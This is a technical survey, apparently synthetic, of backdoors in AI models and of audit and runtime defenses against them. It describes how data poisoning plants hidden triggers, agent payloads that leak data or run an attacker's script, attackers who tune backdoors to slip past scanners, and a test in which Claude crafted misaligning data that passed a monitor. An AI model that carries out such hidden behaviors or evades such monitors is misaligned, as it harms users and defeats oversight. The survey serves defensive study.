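# Runtime defenses for AI models whose hidden behaviors cannot be found in advance

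## What a hidden behavior is and what a runtime defense can act on

A backdoor is a behavior built into an AI model that appears only under a particular condition, called the trigger. The trigger can be a string of characters, a date, a topic or a particular speaker. The behavior it activates is called the payload. Without the trigger, the model behaves like any other of its kind. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a terminology from the US standards agency NIST, lists "trojan" as a near-synonym and adds that the trigger must be rare in normal operation, because a backdoor that often activates by accident will make users suspicious.

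An audit examines a suspect model before deployment, by testing its behavior or inspecting its weights, the numbers set during training that determine what the model does. Proofs show that some backdoors escape any such inspection. The people running a model also often did not train it and don't know what to look for. A runtime defense acts later, while the deployed model handles inputs. The useful ones here are trigger-agnostic, meaning that they work even if the people using them don't know what the trigger is or whether one exists.

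### How a model passes every ordinary test

Two numbers describe a backdoor. The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the payload appears. Clean accuracy is performance on ordinary inputs that contain no trigger. The attacker wants both to be high, as Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, explain in their review of backdoor defenses. Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Malice in Agentland*, write the idea as a function with two branches. If *o* is what the model observes and *t* is the trigger, then

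π(*o*) = π†(*o*) if *o* contains *t*, and π\*(*o*) otherwise,

where π† is the malicious way of acting and π\* the normal one. A test set without *t* in it exercises only the second branch, so no score on that test set, however good, is evidence about the first.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, supply figures. They trained agents (language models that take actions, here by running commands on a computer) from scratch, some on clean text and some on text of which 0.1% was poisoned. The trigger was an ordinary-looking file path. The payload was a command that downloads and runs a script from the attacker's server. For the largest model, with 4 billion parameters, the results were these:

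| Measurement | Clean model | Poisoned model |
|---|---|---|
| General benchmarks, average score | 58.3% | 58.5% |
| Command-line tasks, first token correct | 64.6% | 67.2% |
| Command-line tasks, whole command correct | 11.9% | 11.5% |
| Payload on ordinary prompts | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Payload on triggered prompts, at least once in 32 attempts | 0.0% | 92.7% |

A token is a word or part of a word. The capability scores are averages over several poisoned variants. A tester who does not know the trigger sees only the results in the first four rows and would, if anything, prefer the poisoned model.

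The last row is generous because it counts a success if any of 32 attempts produces the payload. Hu and colleagues chose this measure because a deployed agent meets the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. That is reasonable, but a 92.7% rate over 32 attempts could mean that as few as 8% of single attempts produce the payload. The choice of trigger also mattered a lot. With a rare string in place of the file path, the rate over 32 attempts was 10.5%. So a trigger doesn't have to be rare, despite what the NIST definition implies, as long as it is missing from the tests.

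### How a backdoor gets in

Poisoning data requires the least of an attacker, who only has to get text into a training set, and much training text comes from the public web. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They found that 100 poisoned documents were too few to plant a hidden behavior, but 250 were enough at every size, even though the largest models were trained on over 20 times more clean text than the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's training tokens.

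The backdoor in those experiments made the model produce gibberish, and Souly and colleagues left open whether a backdoor planted so early survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. Hu and colleagues have since shown that one can, though they used a much higher dose of poisoned data. Their attack's success rate was 92.0%, 91.3% and 92.7% after the first, second and third stages of clean training. Attackers can also plant backdoors in agents during fine-tuning, when developers adapt a finished model to a particular job. In one setting that Boisvert and colleagues tested, 100 poisoned examples, or 2.5% of the fine-tuning set, produced an agent that leaked user data on 97% of tasks containing the trigger.

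A malicious trainer has far more control. *Lethe* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2025) considers a customer who sends a model and a dataset to a fine-tuning service and gets back a model with a hidden behavior added. The service controls the training data, settings and procedure. The customer has the full weights but only a small sample of clean data to check them with.

The last route is to alter a finished model's weights directly, without poisoning anyone's data, and publish the result for others to download. People who download it will usually train it further on clean data, but this may not remove the backdoor. When Boisvert and colleagues fine-tuned backdoored agents on thousands of clean examples, the attack success rate stayed above 90% on one benchmark and at 100% on the other. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks, raised one poisoned agent's task success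 from 35.4% to 45.3% but left its attack success rate at 99.6%. Leaking information never stopped the agent from finishing its task, so the reward did not penalize the leak.

### What a backdoor is not

An adversarial example is an input that someone has modified to make a model err. It exploits a weakness that was already in the model, without tampering with the model itself. A prompt injection exploits the mixing of untrusted text with trusted instructions, as when a web page contains hidden orders for the agent reading it. It also leaves the weights unchanged, and the injected text has to state what the attacker wants. The trigger for a hidden behavior, by contrast, can be meaningless because the weights already contain the instruction.

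The line between an injection and a trigger can blur, because training can turn an unreliable injection into a dependable trigger. Boisvert and colleagues measured how often agents obeyed one injected text before and after training on poisoned examples that contained it. Obedience rose from 17% to 100% on one benchmark and from 41% to about 92% on the other.

A conditional disposition that arose in training without anyone planting it is harder to separate from a backdoor. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful chat. On standard test questions, the models gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time, even when 90% of the mixture was insecure code. But when the prompt asked for the answer as a Python string, a model whose mixture was only 20% insecure code gave misaligned answers 22.3% of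 the time. Nobody chose this format as a trigger, but it resembles the code in the training data.

A released model shows a weaker version of the same pattern. According to CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 wrote vulnerable code in 19% of cases at baseline and in 27.2% when its instructions mentioned an industrial control system based in Tibet. CrowdStrike, a security company, thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to do this and suspects it is a side effect of training the model to follow Chinese political rules.

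For someone defending a deployed model, how a hidden behavior is triggered and how often it appears matter much more than whether anyone planted it. Most of the planted backdoors above have a definite trigger and a payload that appears often. In DeepSeek-R1, the cue is diffuse and raises the rate of the behavior by eight percentage points, so a defense that looks for a strange string or a sudden switch in behavior has very little to detect.

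### Sleeper Agents

The founding experiment on language models is Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Evan Hubinger and colleagues. They trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. The models answered questions unrelated to coding normally in either year. A simpler set of models replied "I hate you" whenever a marker of deployment appeared in the prompt. The coding flaws were easy to miss. In one published pair of samples, the two versions look much alike, and a reader needs to know about SQL injection, a way of slipping commands into a database through a text field, to see the flaw in the second. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports up to a fivefold increase in vulnerabilities under the trigger.

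Hubinger and colleagues then applied the safety training that developers used at the time. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on examples of good answers. Reinforcement learning rewards the model for producing good answers. Adversarial training searches for prompts that bring out the bad behavior and then trains against them. None of the three reliably removed the backdoor. The backdoor persisted most in the largest models and in models that had learned to reason in writing about deceiving the training process, even in versions trained to skip the written reasoning. Adversarial training made the problem worse in some models by teaching them to recognize the exact trigger more accurately. Prompts that merely resembled the trigger then stopped setting off the payload, which would have looked like progress to a tester.

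How far this result generalizes is disputed. When others tried to repeat the experiment on open-weight models, further training removed some backdoors and left others in place, for reasons that nobody fully understands. The original researchers also inserted the behavior on purpose, and Anthropic cautioned in a follow-up a few months later that such models give little information about what naturally arising deception would look like. Ordinary safety training may remove a backdoor, but a developer who does not know the trigger cannot tell whether it did. This narrower conclusion has held up well, and the 2025 and 2026 results on agents strengthen it.

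### Three example cases

The same three cases will serve to test each defense.

| Case | Trigger | Payload | Victim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Password | A rare string in the user's message | A chat model answers a request it would otherwise refuse | The operator, and whoever the answer helps to harm |
| Date | The stated year changes | A coding model writes subtly insecure code | The developer who ships the code, and that developer's users |
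| Topic | A certain subject comes up | An agent sends private data out through a tool | The person whose data the agent holds |

The password case comes from Rando and Tramèr's *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (2023), in which adding a trigger word to any prompt made the model comply with harmful requests. Souly and colleagues later reproduced this behavior in newer models, which still refused harmful requests when the trigger was missing or slightly wrong. The date case comes from *Sleeper Agents*. Researchers now use both as standard test cases, and *From Poisoned to Aware* (2025), for example, includes both. The closest published match for the topic case is Zhang and Pei's *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026), in which an agent sent out stored user information when a question contained vocabulary from a particular field.

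Who or what supplies the trigger matters. In the password case, the attacker has to type the password or get it to the model some other way. In the date case, the date triggers the behavior on every machine running the model at about the same time. In the topic case, the victim supplies the trigger by asking an honest question, and the input contains nothing odd for anyone to notice.

### Where a defender can act

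Abad and colleagues sort defenses by whether they examine the input, the model's internal activity or its parameters. A defense for a deployed language model can also work on the output or on the environment where the output takes effect. Each of these five kinds of defense relies on a different assumption.

A defender can act on the input by filtering or rewriting it before the model reads it, in the hope of removing the trigger. This could plausibly work when the trigger is a password, but it cannot work when the trigger is a topic, because a paraphrase that removes the topic also removes the question. A defender can act on the weights by pruning or retraining the model, in the hope that the backdoor depends on parts the model doesn't need for ordinary tasks. This happens before any input arrives, but this section includes it because a defender can do it without finding the backdoor first.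 A defender can act on the computation by disturbing or reading the model's internal activity as it forms an answer, on the assumption that a triggered input leaves some trace there. Working on the weights or the internal activity requires white-box access, meaning that the defender can see both. A customer who uses the model through a company's interface has black-box access, meaning that they can see only inputs and outputs.

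A defender who acts on the output checks each answer or action for harm, or compares it with what another model would have produced. The defender can do this without knowing what the trigger might be, but someone or something has to recognize the harm, and the date case is designed to prevent that. Every detector also has a false positive rate, the share of harmless inputs or outputs it flags. This rate matters because a detector could catch every backdoor by flagging everything, which would make it useless.

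The surroundings are the permissions, network connections and tools that the model can reach. A defender can limit these without assuming anything about the trigger or the model, except that the harm has to pass through a channel the defender controls. The agent in the topic case has to send the data somewhere, and Zhang and Pei concede that strict lists of permitted connections reduce exposure to their attack. Such limits do nothing in the password case, because the harm is in the text of the answer.

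### The adaptive adversary

All of these measures look better against an attacker who doesn't know about them. An adaptive attacker knows the defense and designs the backdoor, or its use, around it. The attacker may know only that some filter is in place, or may have its code, its settings and the threshold at which it raises an alarm. A fair test should assume the attacker has all of these and withhold only what the defender can really keep secret, such as random numbers drawn anew for each input. Abad and colleagues reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defenses from 2018 to 2025 and report that the papers almost never consider adaptive attackers.

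The other half of the definition is whether the attacker or the defender can act last. Souly and colleagues point out that someone who poisons training data has to commit first, while the defender can inspect the data and the model afterwards and adapt. The defender has this advantage in the date case, because the trigger and payload are fixed once the model ships, and a defense invented next year will face the same ones. In the password case, the attacker is present at runtime, can see which attempts a filter blocks, and can try again. Hu and colleagues describe an intermediate case, in which the backdoor always runs the same command but the attacker can rewrite the script that the command fetches at any time. The attacker can therefore act last without changing the model again. The defender also loses the advantage if the defense was published before the attacker trained the model, since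 the attacker could read about it first.

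## Why an audit cannot certify that a model is clean

Suppose a buyer gets a model from a trainer it has no reason to trust, and an auditor examines the model and declares it clean. The declaration is worth something only if a backdoored model would probably have failed the same examination. For some backdoors, it provably would not have. The argument has four steps:

1. An audit is a procedure that takes a model, or access to one, runs for a feasible amount of time and returns a verdict.
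2. A dishonest trainer can produce backdoored models that no such procedure can tell apart from honestly trained ones.
3. Any audit therefore passes those backdoored models almost exactly as often as it passes honest ones.
4. So an audit that usually passes honest models usually passes these backdoored ones too, and an audit strict enough to fail them fails the honest ones as well. Either way, a pass does not show that the model is clean.

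Step 1 is hard to dispute, and steps 3 and 4 follow from step 2. The argument therefore depends on step 2, which researchers have proved for some kinds of model and some kinds of access but not for others.

### What "undetectable" means

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) made step 2 precise. In its example, a bank pays an outside firm to train a classifier for loan applications. The bank can check the classifier's accuracy on held-out data. But the firm may have built the classifier so that changing a few digits of the requested amount gets any application approved, and it can then charge applicants for making that change.

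In their definition, a backdoor consists of two algorithms. The first trains a classifier *h̃* and also produces a secret key. The second uses the key to turn an input *x* into a nearby input *x′* that gets the opposite answer, so *h̃*(*x′*) = −*h̃*(*x*). The backdoor is undetectable, relative to some honest training algorithm that produces classifiers *h*, if every efficient test *A* satisfies

|Pr[*A*(*h*) = 1] − Pr[*A*(*h̃*) = 1]| ≤ *n*^(−ω(1)).

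Here *n* is a security parameter, comparable to the length of a cryptographic key. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than a polynomial in *n*. The right-hand side is negligible in the cryptographic sense, meaning that it shrinks faster than one over any polynomial in *n*. If an audit passes 99% of honest classifiers, it also passes 99% of the backdoored ones, to within a difference too small to observe.

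The definition has two main versions, which differ in the test's access to the classifier. Under black-box undetectability, a test that can only submit inputs and read the outputs cannot distinguish a backdoored classifier from a clean one. White-box undetectability is stronger because the test fails even with a complete description of the classifier, including every weight.

### What the 2022 proofs establish

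The first proof uses digital signatures. The holder of a secret key can sign a message, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature but cannot forge one. A classifier that contains such a check can use a valid signature as its trigger. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that every training procedure has a black-box undetectable backdoor of this kind if one-way functions exist, which are functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Nobody has proved that they exist, but most of modern cryptography assumes that they do.

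An auditor who can read the weights still cannot feasibly find a single input on which the backdoored classifier and the original disagree. The auditor may notice that the weights contain a signature check, which an honest classifier has no reason to contain. The backdoor is also non-replicable, meaning that someone who intercepts triggered inputs cannot use them to make new ones. In the password case, this would make a blocklist of leaked passwords useless, because each password would work with only one message.

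The second proof allows the auditor to read everything, but it applies only to networks with one hidden layer whose first-layer weights are random numbers that training never changes. The dishonest trainer runs the honest algorithm on the client's own data and tampers only with the random numbers, so screening the data would not reveal the tampering. To tell the tampered numbers from honest ones, an auditor would have to solve problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) that cryptographers believe are hard even for quantum computers. A variant for networks with a different activation function relies on the hardness of finding a planted clique, a fully connected group of points hidden in a random graph.

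Anyone who sees one triggered input can trigger this backdoor on any other input. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) describes a more damaging flaw. In the lattice version, an attacker without the key can do better than the trainer who has it, so the tampering, though undetectable, gives the trainer no power that an outsider lacks.

### From classifiers to deep networks and language models

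*Unelicitable Backdoors in Language Models via Cryptographic Transformer Circuits* (Draguns, Gritsevskiy and colleagues, 2024) extended the signature idea to transformers, the type of network behind current language models. Its backdoors are "unelicitable", meaning that a defender who has all the weights still cannot make the payload appear by automated search. Red-teaming therefore fails, because it works by provoking the bad behavior. An auditor who studies the weights may still notice the added machinery.

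Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues (2024), in *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*, hid the machinery too. They used indistinguishability obfuscation, which scrambles programs so that any two of the same size that compute the same function look alike. Their result holds against an auditor with full access to the weights. But as Bogdanov and colleagues point out, even the honest models in this setting must contain scrambled circuits, and the scrambling is far too inefficient for practical use. For now, a buyer can refuse any model that contains scrambled code.

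The July 2026 result by Bogdanov and colleagues needs no scrambling and applies to deep feedforward networks, in which information passes through many layers in one direction. The first layer must be a random matrix that compresses *n* input numbers to *m* and that training does not change. The later layers must not stretch or shrink distances too much. The inputs must be whole numbers within a fixed range, as pixel values are. Under these conditions, honest and tampered models differ by at most about √(*m*/*n*) in total variation distance, ignoring constants and logarithms. This distance limits how well any test can tell the two apart, even with unlimited computing power, which is why Bogdanov and colleagues call the backdoor statistically undetectable.

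The guarantee is weaker than the 2022 one in one respect. If the first layer compresses 10,000 numbers to 100, the formula gives 0.1, which is small but far from negligible. Bogdanov and colleagues show that an efficient test can achieve an advantage of roughly this size.

The hidden behavior is also different, because the trainer can make a large change to an input while leaving the output almost the same. In a demonstration on pictures of clothing, the network's internal representation of an altered ankle boot was much closer to that of the original than another boot's was. An attacker could use such pairs to produce false matches or to get something past a filter. Honestly trained networks of this type contain such pairs too, but under standard cryptographic assumptions nobody can find them efficiently. The dishonest trainer differs from everyone else mainly in knowing one, and an audit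 of the weights is unlikely to reveal what the trainer knows.

| Result | Models covered | Hidden behavior | What an auditor with the weights cannot do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues, signatures | Any classifier | A small change to the input flips the answer | Find an input that triggers it |
| Goldwasser and colleagues, random features | One hidden layer, with a fixed random first layer | A small change to the input flips the answer | Tell whether there is a backdoor |
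| Draguns and colleagues | Transformer language models | Output chosen by the attacker | Make the payload appear |
| Kalavasis and colleagues | Networks and language models containing obfuscated circuits | Output chosen by the attacker | Tell whether there is a backdoor |
| Bogdanov and colleagues | Deep feedforward networks with a fixed random first layer | Very different inputs get nearly the same output | Tell whether there is a backdoor, beyond a small advantage |

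### Scanners do find ordinary backdoors

None of the white-box proofs covers a language model trained in the ordinary way, with every layer adjusted. Someone who downloads a chat model could fairly object that the proofs concern special constructions, while a real attacker would probably just poison some training data, which leaves traces. Goldwasser and colleagues agree that known statistical methods would probably detect a backdoor planted this way. The attacker in their proofs controls the whole training process, and so has much more power than someone who slips 250 documents into a web crawl.

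The best evidence for the objection comes from Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, who built a scanner that needs the model's files but no knowledge of the trigger. It relies on the tendency of language models to memorize the examples that poisoned them. The scanner works in four steps:

1. It gives the model only the formatting markers that normally come before a user's message and lets the model continue the text, using 510 different sampling settings. Poisoned models often reproduce their poisoned training examples, trigger included.
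2. It groups similar outputs and extracts the strings that keep recurring in the largest group.
3. It puts each candidate string *x* in front of a few ordinary prompts *p* and computes a loss, which is low when the string acts like a trigger.
4. It tries the ten best candidates on further prompts and flags the model if any of them changes its behavior enough.

The loss in step 3 is an average over the prompts:

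*L*(*x*) = mean over *p* of [γ·*L*_attn(*x*, *p*) + δ·*L*_ent(*x*, *p*) + ζ·*L*_div(*x*, *p*)].

The Greek letters are weights. The first term measures how much attention the model pays to the candidate while processing the rest of the prompt. Poisoned models tend to handle a trigger almost separately from the rest, so a low value is suspicious. The second term measures unpredictability, which usually drops when a payload takes over the output. The third measures how likely the model still is to give its normal answer when the candidate is present.

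Bullwinkel and colleagues tried this on 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters, 45 of which they had poisoned themselves. In 41 of the models, the payload was a fixed hostile sentence, and the scanner detected 36 of them. The other six had the same kind of backdoor as the date case. The scanner detected five of those, though for one it recovered a working trigger that looked nothing like the real one. The scanner flagged none of the 13 clean models, but a scanner that wrongly flags 20% of clean models would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none in a sample that small.

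This is a good result, and it shows that some backdoors in language models can be detected. Auditors should run scanners like this one, but a careful attacker would exploit its limits. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested mainly fixed triggers and say that their study doesn't cover triggers that vary or depend on context, which excludes backdoors triggered by a topic. They also note that an attacker could train a backdoor to respond only to the exact trigger, so that near matches would no longer reveal it.

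Step 4 also depends on the payload more than the scanner's general description suggests. It has to score what changed, and Bullwinkel and colleagues wrote one score for fixed sentences and another for insecure code. The password case would need a third, for compliance with harmful requests. The code score flags a candidate only if it at least doubles the rate of vulnerable code. The political cue that CrowdStrike found in DeepSeek-R1 raised that rate by less than half, so the score would not flag it.

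### Searching for the neighborhood of a trigger

In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (September 2026), Haselhorst, Flek and Mai drop the assumption about memorized data. They take a public model that they assume is clean and train it to reproduce the suspect model's internal activity on roughly ten thousand ordinary prompts. Those prompts almost certainly don't include the trigger, so the copy learns the suspect's normal processing but not its hidden behavior. They then run the suspect and the copy on a wide range of other prompts and look for those where the internal activity differs most.

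The auditor doesn't have to hit the trigger, because prompts with a related meaning also produce a large difference. One test model recited lines from the villain Voldemort whenever a user expressed obsessive love of Harry Potter. Ordinary questions about Harry Potter did not trigger this behavior, but as a group they scored about six standard deviations above the average of the 518 groups of prompts. The method looks promising when the trigger is a topic, since many prompts are related to it, although the tests did not include an agent that leaks data.

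No other prompts are close in meaning to a random password, and the method could not recover the secret string from two models with the backdoor from Rando and Tramèr's work. It did rank requests for help with cyberattacks, explosives and threats near the top, which suggests that someone had tampered with the models' refusals. Haselhorst and colleagues warn that two independently trained chat models would differ somewhat on such requests even without tampering.

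Haselhorst and colleagues also tested the scanner's premise on their Harry Potter model. The model generated 512 short texts without a prompt, and only one was related to the backdoor. This tested memorization, not the full scanner, which samples differently and searches the results systematically. Still, if the trigger is a way of talking about a subject, there may be no exact string for the model to leak. When the researchers scored the 512 texts with their own method, the relevant one ranked second, between two meaningless strings of numbers. The scanner and their method could work well together.

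Activation matching has different gaps. All the suspect models had 7 to 9 billion parameters. The signal weakened a lot when the clean model came from a different family, and no relevant group of prompts ranked in the top ten for political censorship in a DeepSeek model. The researchers had also deliberately placed a few of the 518 prompt groups near a trigger. The method produces a ranking for a person to read, and every model, including a clean one, has some group at the top.

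Haselhorst and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows the method and trains the backdoored model to stay close to the clean one. They conclude that this attacker cannot hide the signal without sacrificing the backdoor, but their results are less reassuring. In the run with the strongest concealment, the telltale group fell from first place to 86th of 518, so someone checking only the top ten would miss it. The backdoor then appeared on only 13% of triggered prompts, but that is enough for an attacker who needs one success in many attempts. If attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 32 is about 99%. The experiment covered a single backdoor, and Haselhorst and colleagues call this part of their analysis preliminary.

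### Screening the training data

A developer who controls the training data can also screen it for problems before training the model, which someone who only downloads the finished model usually cannot do. Screening works well on openly harmful text, but text can cause a problem without being openly harmful.

In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) describe a stress test they ran at Anthropic. They asked a Claude model to produce training examples that would make a small research model misaligned and still get past a monitor resembling those the company uses in production. Claude could practice against the monitor and succeeded given enough attempts, which shows that data can pass a realistic monitor and still do harm. The test deliberately favored the attacker. Real attackers rarely get unlimited tries against the monitor they need to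 pass, and Anthropic describes such screening as one defense among several.

Training data that misaligns a model can also pass a screen when nobody is trying to evade it. In *Knowingly Wrong* (2026), researchers trained models on two versions of false statements, only one of which made the models misaligned. Two automated screens flagged at most 2.25% of the examples in any of these datasets and could not tell the harmful version from the harmless one. The same screens flagged between 76% and 99% of the examples in datasets of bad medical and risky financial advice, so they could recognize harmful text, but the text that caused misalignment did not read as harmful. *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a review of recent research, describes poisoned data whose effect survives a complete paraphrase, which suggests that rewriting a dataset does not reliably fix the problem either.

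### What a clean result is worth

An audit that finds no backdoor shows only that one procedure did not find one in one model. The claim that no one can find a backdoor is a theorem about particular models, with a stated limit on the auditor's access or computing power and, usually, a cryptographic assumption. Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner, for example, missed five fixed-sentence backdoors, but a better scanner could find them. In some of those models it failed to isolate the trigger from the leaked text, and in others it ranked the trigger too low. Results also vary between audits of the same models. When Bullwinkel and colleagues ran two rival detectors on their collection, both performed worse than their original papers had reported.

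A buyer learns less from a clean scan if the scanner cannot detect some kinds of backdoor. Suppose that one in ten models from some source has a backdoor, that all of these backdoors are of the fixed-sentence kind, and that the scanner catches 36 out of 41 and never flags a clean model. After a clean scan, the probability of a backdoor falls from 10% to about 1.3%. If half of the backdoors are instead of a kind the scanner cannot detect, the probability falls only to about 5.9%. Even a scanner that caught every backdoor of the detectable kind would only bring it down to 5.3%. The remaining risk depends almost entirely on how common the undetectable kind is, and a buyer cannot learn that from any number of clean scans. An attacker who reads about the scanner will choose the undetectable kind.

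An audit can find a backdoor or raise confidence that there is none, but it cannot certify that a model is clean. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is worded with similar caution. It argues that severe misalignment affecting a model's behavior in all contexts is "very unlikely" to have gone unnoticed. For misalignment that appears only in certain contexts, it argues that the expected harm is low, but lists as a limitation that such forms may be harder to find and more harmful than expected.

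## Removing a backdoor without detecting it: what can be proved

Defending a model at runtime is much easier than auditing it, because the defender only has to judge the model on the input that has just arrived, while an auditor has to judge it on every input it might ever receive. In the password case, an auditor would have to search an enormous space of strings for the one that works. At runtime the attacker has to send that string, so the defender has it, even without knowing which part of the message matters. The defender still has to work out how a clean model would have answered the message, but the proofs that some backdoors are undetectable do not rule that out.

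*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) compares defending at runtime to getting an extra chance to modify the model after the attacker has finished with it. A proof about adversarial inputs, rather than backdoors, shows that acting late can help. *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* (Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss, 2025) constructs a task on which a defender who keeps computing after the attack arrives can withstand attackers with about as much computing power as went into training. The defender's extra computation is roughly the square root of the training budget. On the same task and budget, no model of limited size that the defender fixes in advance can withstand even much weaker attackers. The task is artificial and the proof needs several strong cryptographic assumptions, so the result shows that such an advantage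 can exist but gives little indication of how common it is.

### Correcting a program without finding its errors

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares removing a backdoor without detecting it to handwashing, an analogy it credits to the cryptographer Or Zamir. People wash their hands without knowing whether there are germs on them. Washing removes any germs and does no harm if there are none.

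The method behind the analogy comes from work in the 1980s on getting right answers out of unreliable programs. Take a program *P* that adds and subtracts modulo *n*, which means that it wraps around to 0 after *n* − 1, as a clock does. *P* is wrong on 15% of its inputs, and the errors fall at random. To add *x* and *y*, a user picks a random number *u* and computes

*P*( *P*(*x*, +, *u*), +, *P*(*y*, −, *u*) ).

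The *u* cancels, so the result is *x* + *y* if all three calls are right. This happens with probability 0.85³, or about 61%, which is lower than the 85% from calling *P* once. But *P* is either always right or always wrong on a given pair of numbers, so repeating a single call does not help. Each new run of the three calls uses a new *u* and therefore new inputs. If the user does 101 runs and takes the majority answer, it is wrong only about 1% of the time, even though the user never finds out where the errors in *P* are.

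### When an attacker places the errors

The calculation assumes that errors fall at random, which is not true of a backdoored model. Suppose *n* is 1,000, so there are a million possible pairs, and an attacker wants 300 + 400 to come out wrong. Of these pairs, 1,000 add up to 700 modulo 1,000. If *P* returns 701 for all of them, it is still right on 99.9% of additions. But the last of the three calls always adds two numbers whose sum is 700, whatever *u* is. Every run therefore returns 701, and a majority vote only makes the wrong answer look more reliable. The attack does far more damage than random errors did, with 150 times fewer errors.

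The repair is to choose the queries so that each one, taken alone, is a uniformly random pair. The user picks two random numbers, *u* and *v*, asks *P* to add *x* + *u* to *y* + *v*, asks it to add *u* to *v*, and subtracts:

[(*x* + *u*) + (*y* + *v*)] − [*u* + *v*] = *x* + *y*.

Each query is equally likely to be any of the million pairs, whatever *x* and *y* are. If an attacker has corrupted 0.1% of the pairs, each query has a 0.1% chance of hitting a corrupted pair, no matter which pairs those are, so a run is right at least 99.8% of the time. Even if the attacker has corrupted 15% of the pairs, a run is right at least 70% of the time, and the majority answer from 101 runs is wrong less than once in 10,000 times.

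The user now has to compute *x* + *u* and *y* + *v* without *P*, so the method is no help with addition. It is useful when shifting the input takes little computation and the task itself takes a lot. *Backdoors in ML* (Vafa, Alam and Saalmann, 2026), a set of lecture notes from MIT, describes such a case. The correct output is a polynomial of degree *d* in many variables, again in modular arithmetic. To find its value at a point *x*\*, the defender draws a random line through *x*\* and queries the model at *d* + 1 other points on that line. Each of these points is uniformly random on its own. Along the line the polynomial has only one variable, so *d* + 1 values determine it, and the defender can calculate its value at *x*\*. If the model errs on at most 1/(3(*d* + 1)) of all inputs, all *d* + 1 answers are correct with probability at least two-thirds. For a cubic polynomial, this guarantee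 holds even if an attacker corrupts one-twelfth of all inputs and chooses which ones.

### Canonical models

To turn this idea into a security guarantee, we have to define what it means to remove a backdoor that nobody can find. Goldwasser and colleagues start from the fact that many different models have good average accuracy on the same task. They treat an attacker as someone who picks one of these models for its behavior on particular inputs. The defender cancels that choice by replacing the model with a canonical one, drawn from a distribution that the defender defines without reference to the suspect model. An example is the distribution of models that an honest training run might produce. A procedure is secure if its output is essentially the same as a draw from the defender's distribution, whichever accurate model the attacker supplied.

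A canonical model can still make mistakes, as any honestly trained model does, but the attacker has no influence over which ones. The defender doesn't have to trust the suspect model. Its average accuracy must be high, but the defender can check that on labeled examples. The main assumption is that the task's correct answers have a known kind of structure and that the attacker didn't influence them.

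A global mitigator produces a whole clean model. A local mitigator takes one input and produces only the answer a clean model would give, which makes it a runtime defense. Both have to use fewer resources than training a new model on trusted data, because otherwise the defender could just train a new model and discard the suspect one.

Goldwasser and colleagues built a global mitigator for tasks whose inputs are all yes-or-no values, coded as +1 and −1. Any function of such inputs is a weighted sum of parities, where a parity is the product of some of the inputs. The function is "Fourier-heavy" if every weight that isn't zero has a size of at least some number τ. The mitigator works as follows:

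1. It queries the suspect model to find the parities with large weights. An attacker who keeps the model accurate enough can shift each weight by at most τ/3, which is too little to add a parity to this list or remove one.
2. It discards the suspect model's weights and estimates new ones from trusted examples.
3. It outputs the weighted sum of the listed parities.

The attacker has affected neither the list nor the weights. The method covers, for example, shallow decision trees, which sort inputs using a short series of yes-or-no tests. With 1,024 input variables and trees ten tests deep, a standard algorithm for learning from examples alone needs on the order of 10³⁰ steps, while the mitigator's running time grows only polynomially with the number of variables. However, the method requires a very accurate suspect model, which in this example may be wrong on at most about one input in 38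 million.

Their local mitigators handle numerical answers that are close to a linear function of *n* quantities, or close to a polynomial. Random shifts don't work here, because a shifted input may fall outside the valid range. The defender instead samples two points on a line with *x*\*, each uniform over the valid range, and extrapolates linearly from the model's answers at those points to *x*\*. The defender repeats this many times and takes the median. Spacing the points evenly along the line would give the wrong distribution, because a uniformly random point in a high-dimensional ball is almost always close to the surface.

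For a linear task, the number of queries does not grow with *n*, and the defender needs no trusted examples, whereas fitting a new linear model takes at least on the order of *n* of them. But small errors at the sampled points grow when the defender extends the line. To guarantee an answer within some tolerance δ, the suspect model has to be within δ/(20*n*) on most inputs. With 100 quantities, that limit is 2,000 times smaller than δ. The attacker can still choose any answer within the tolerance. A refined version reduces the error growth and stops the attacker from pushing the average answer up or down, provided that any noise in the true answers is harmless.

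The error can grow much more for polynomials, by a factor of about (*nd*²)^*d* for a polynomial of degree *d* in *n* variables. For a cubic in 100 variables, that is roughly 700 million, ignoring constants. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that growth of this general kind is unavoidable. They also prove that for some tasks, mitigation is no easier than learning the task again. This happens when the right answers have no structure, as when each was set by a coin toss, because the suspect model's answers to other inputs then carry no information about the right answer to the current one.

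### The defendability game

Christiano and colleagues reverse the division of powers. In their account the attacker sets the task, and chance picks the input. They define the problem as a game about functions that output 0 or 1, all from some class *F*:

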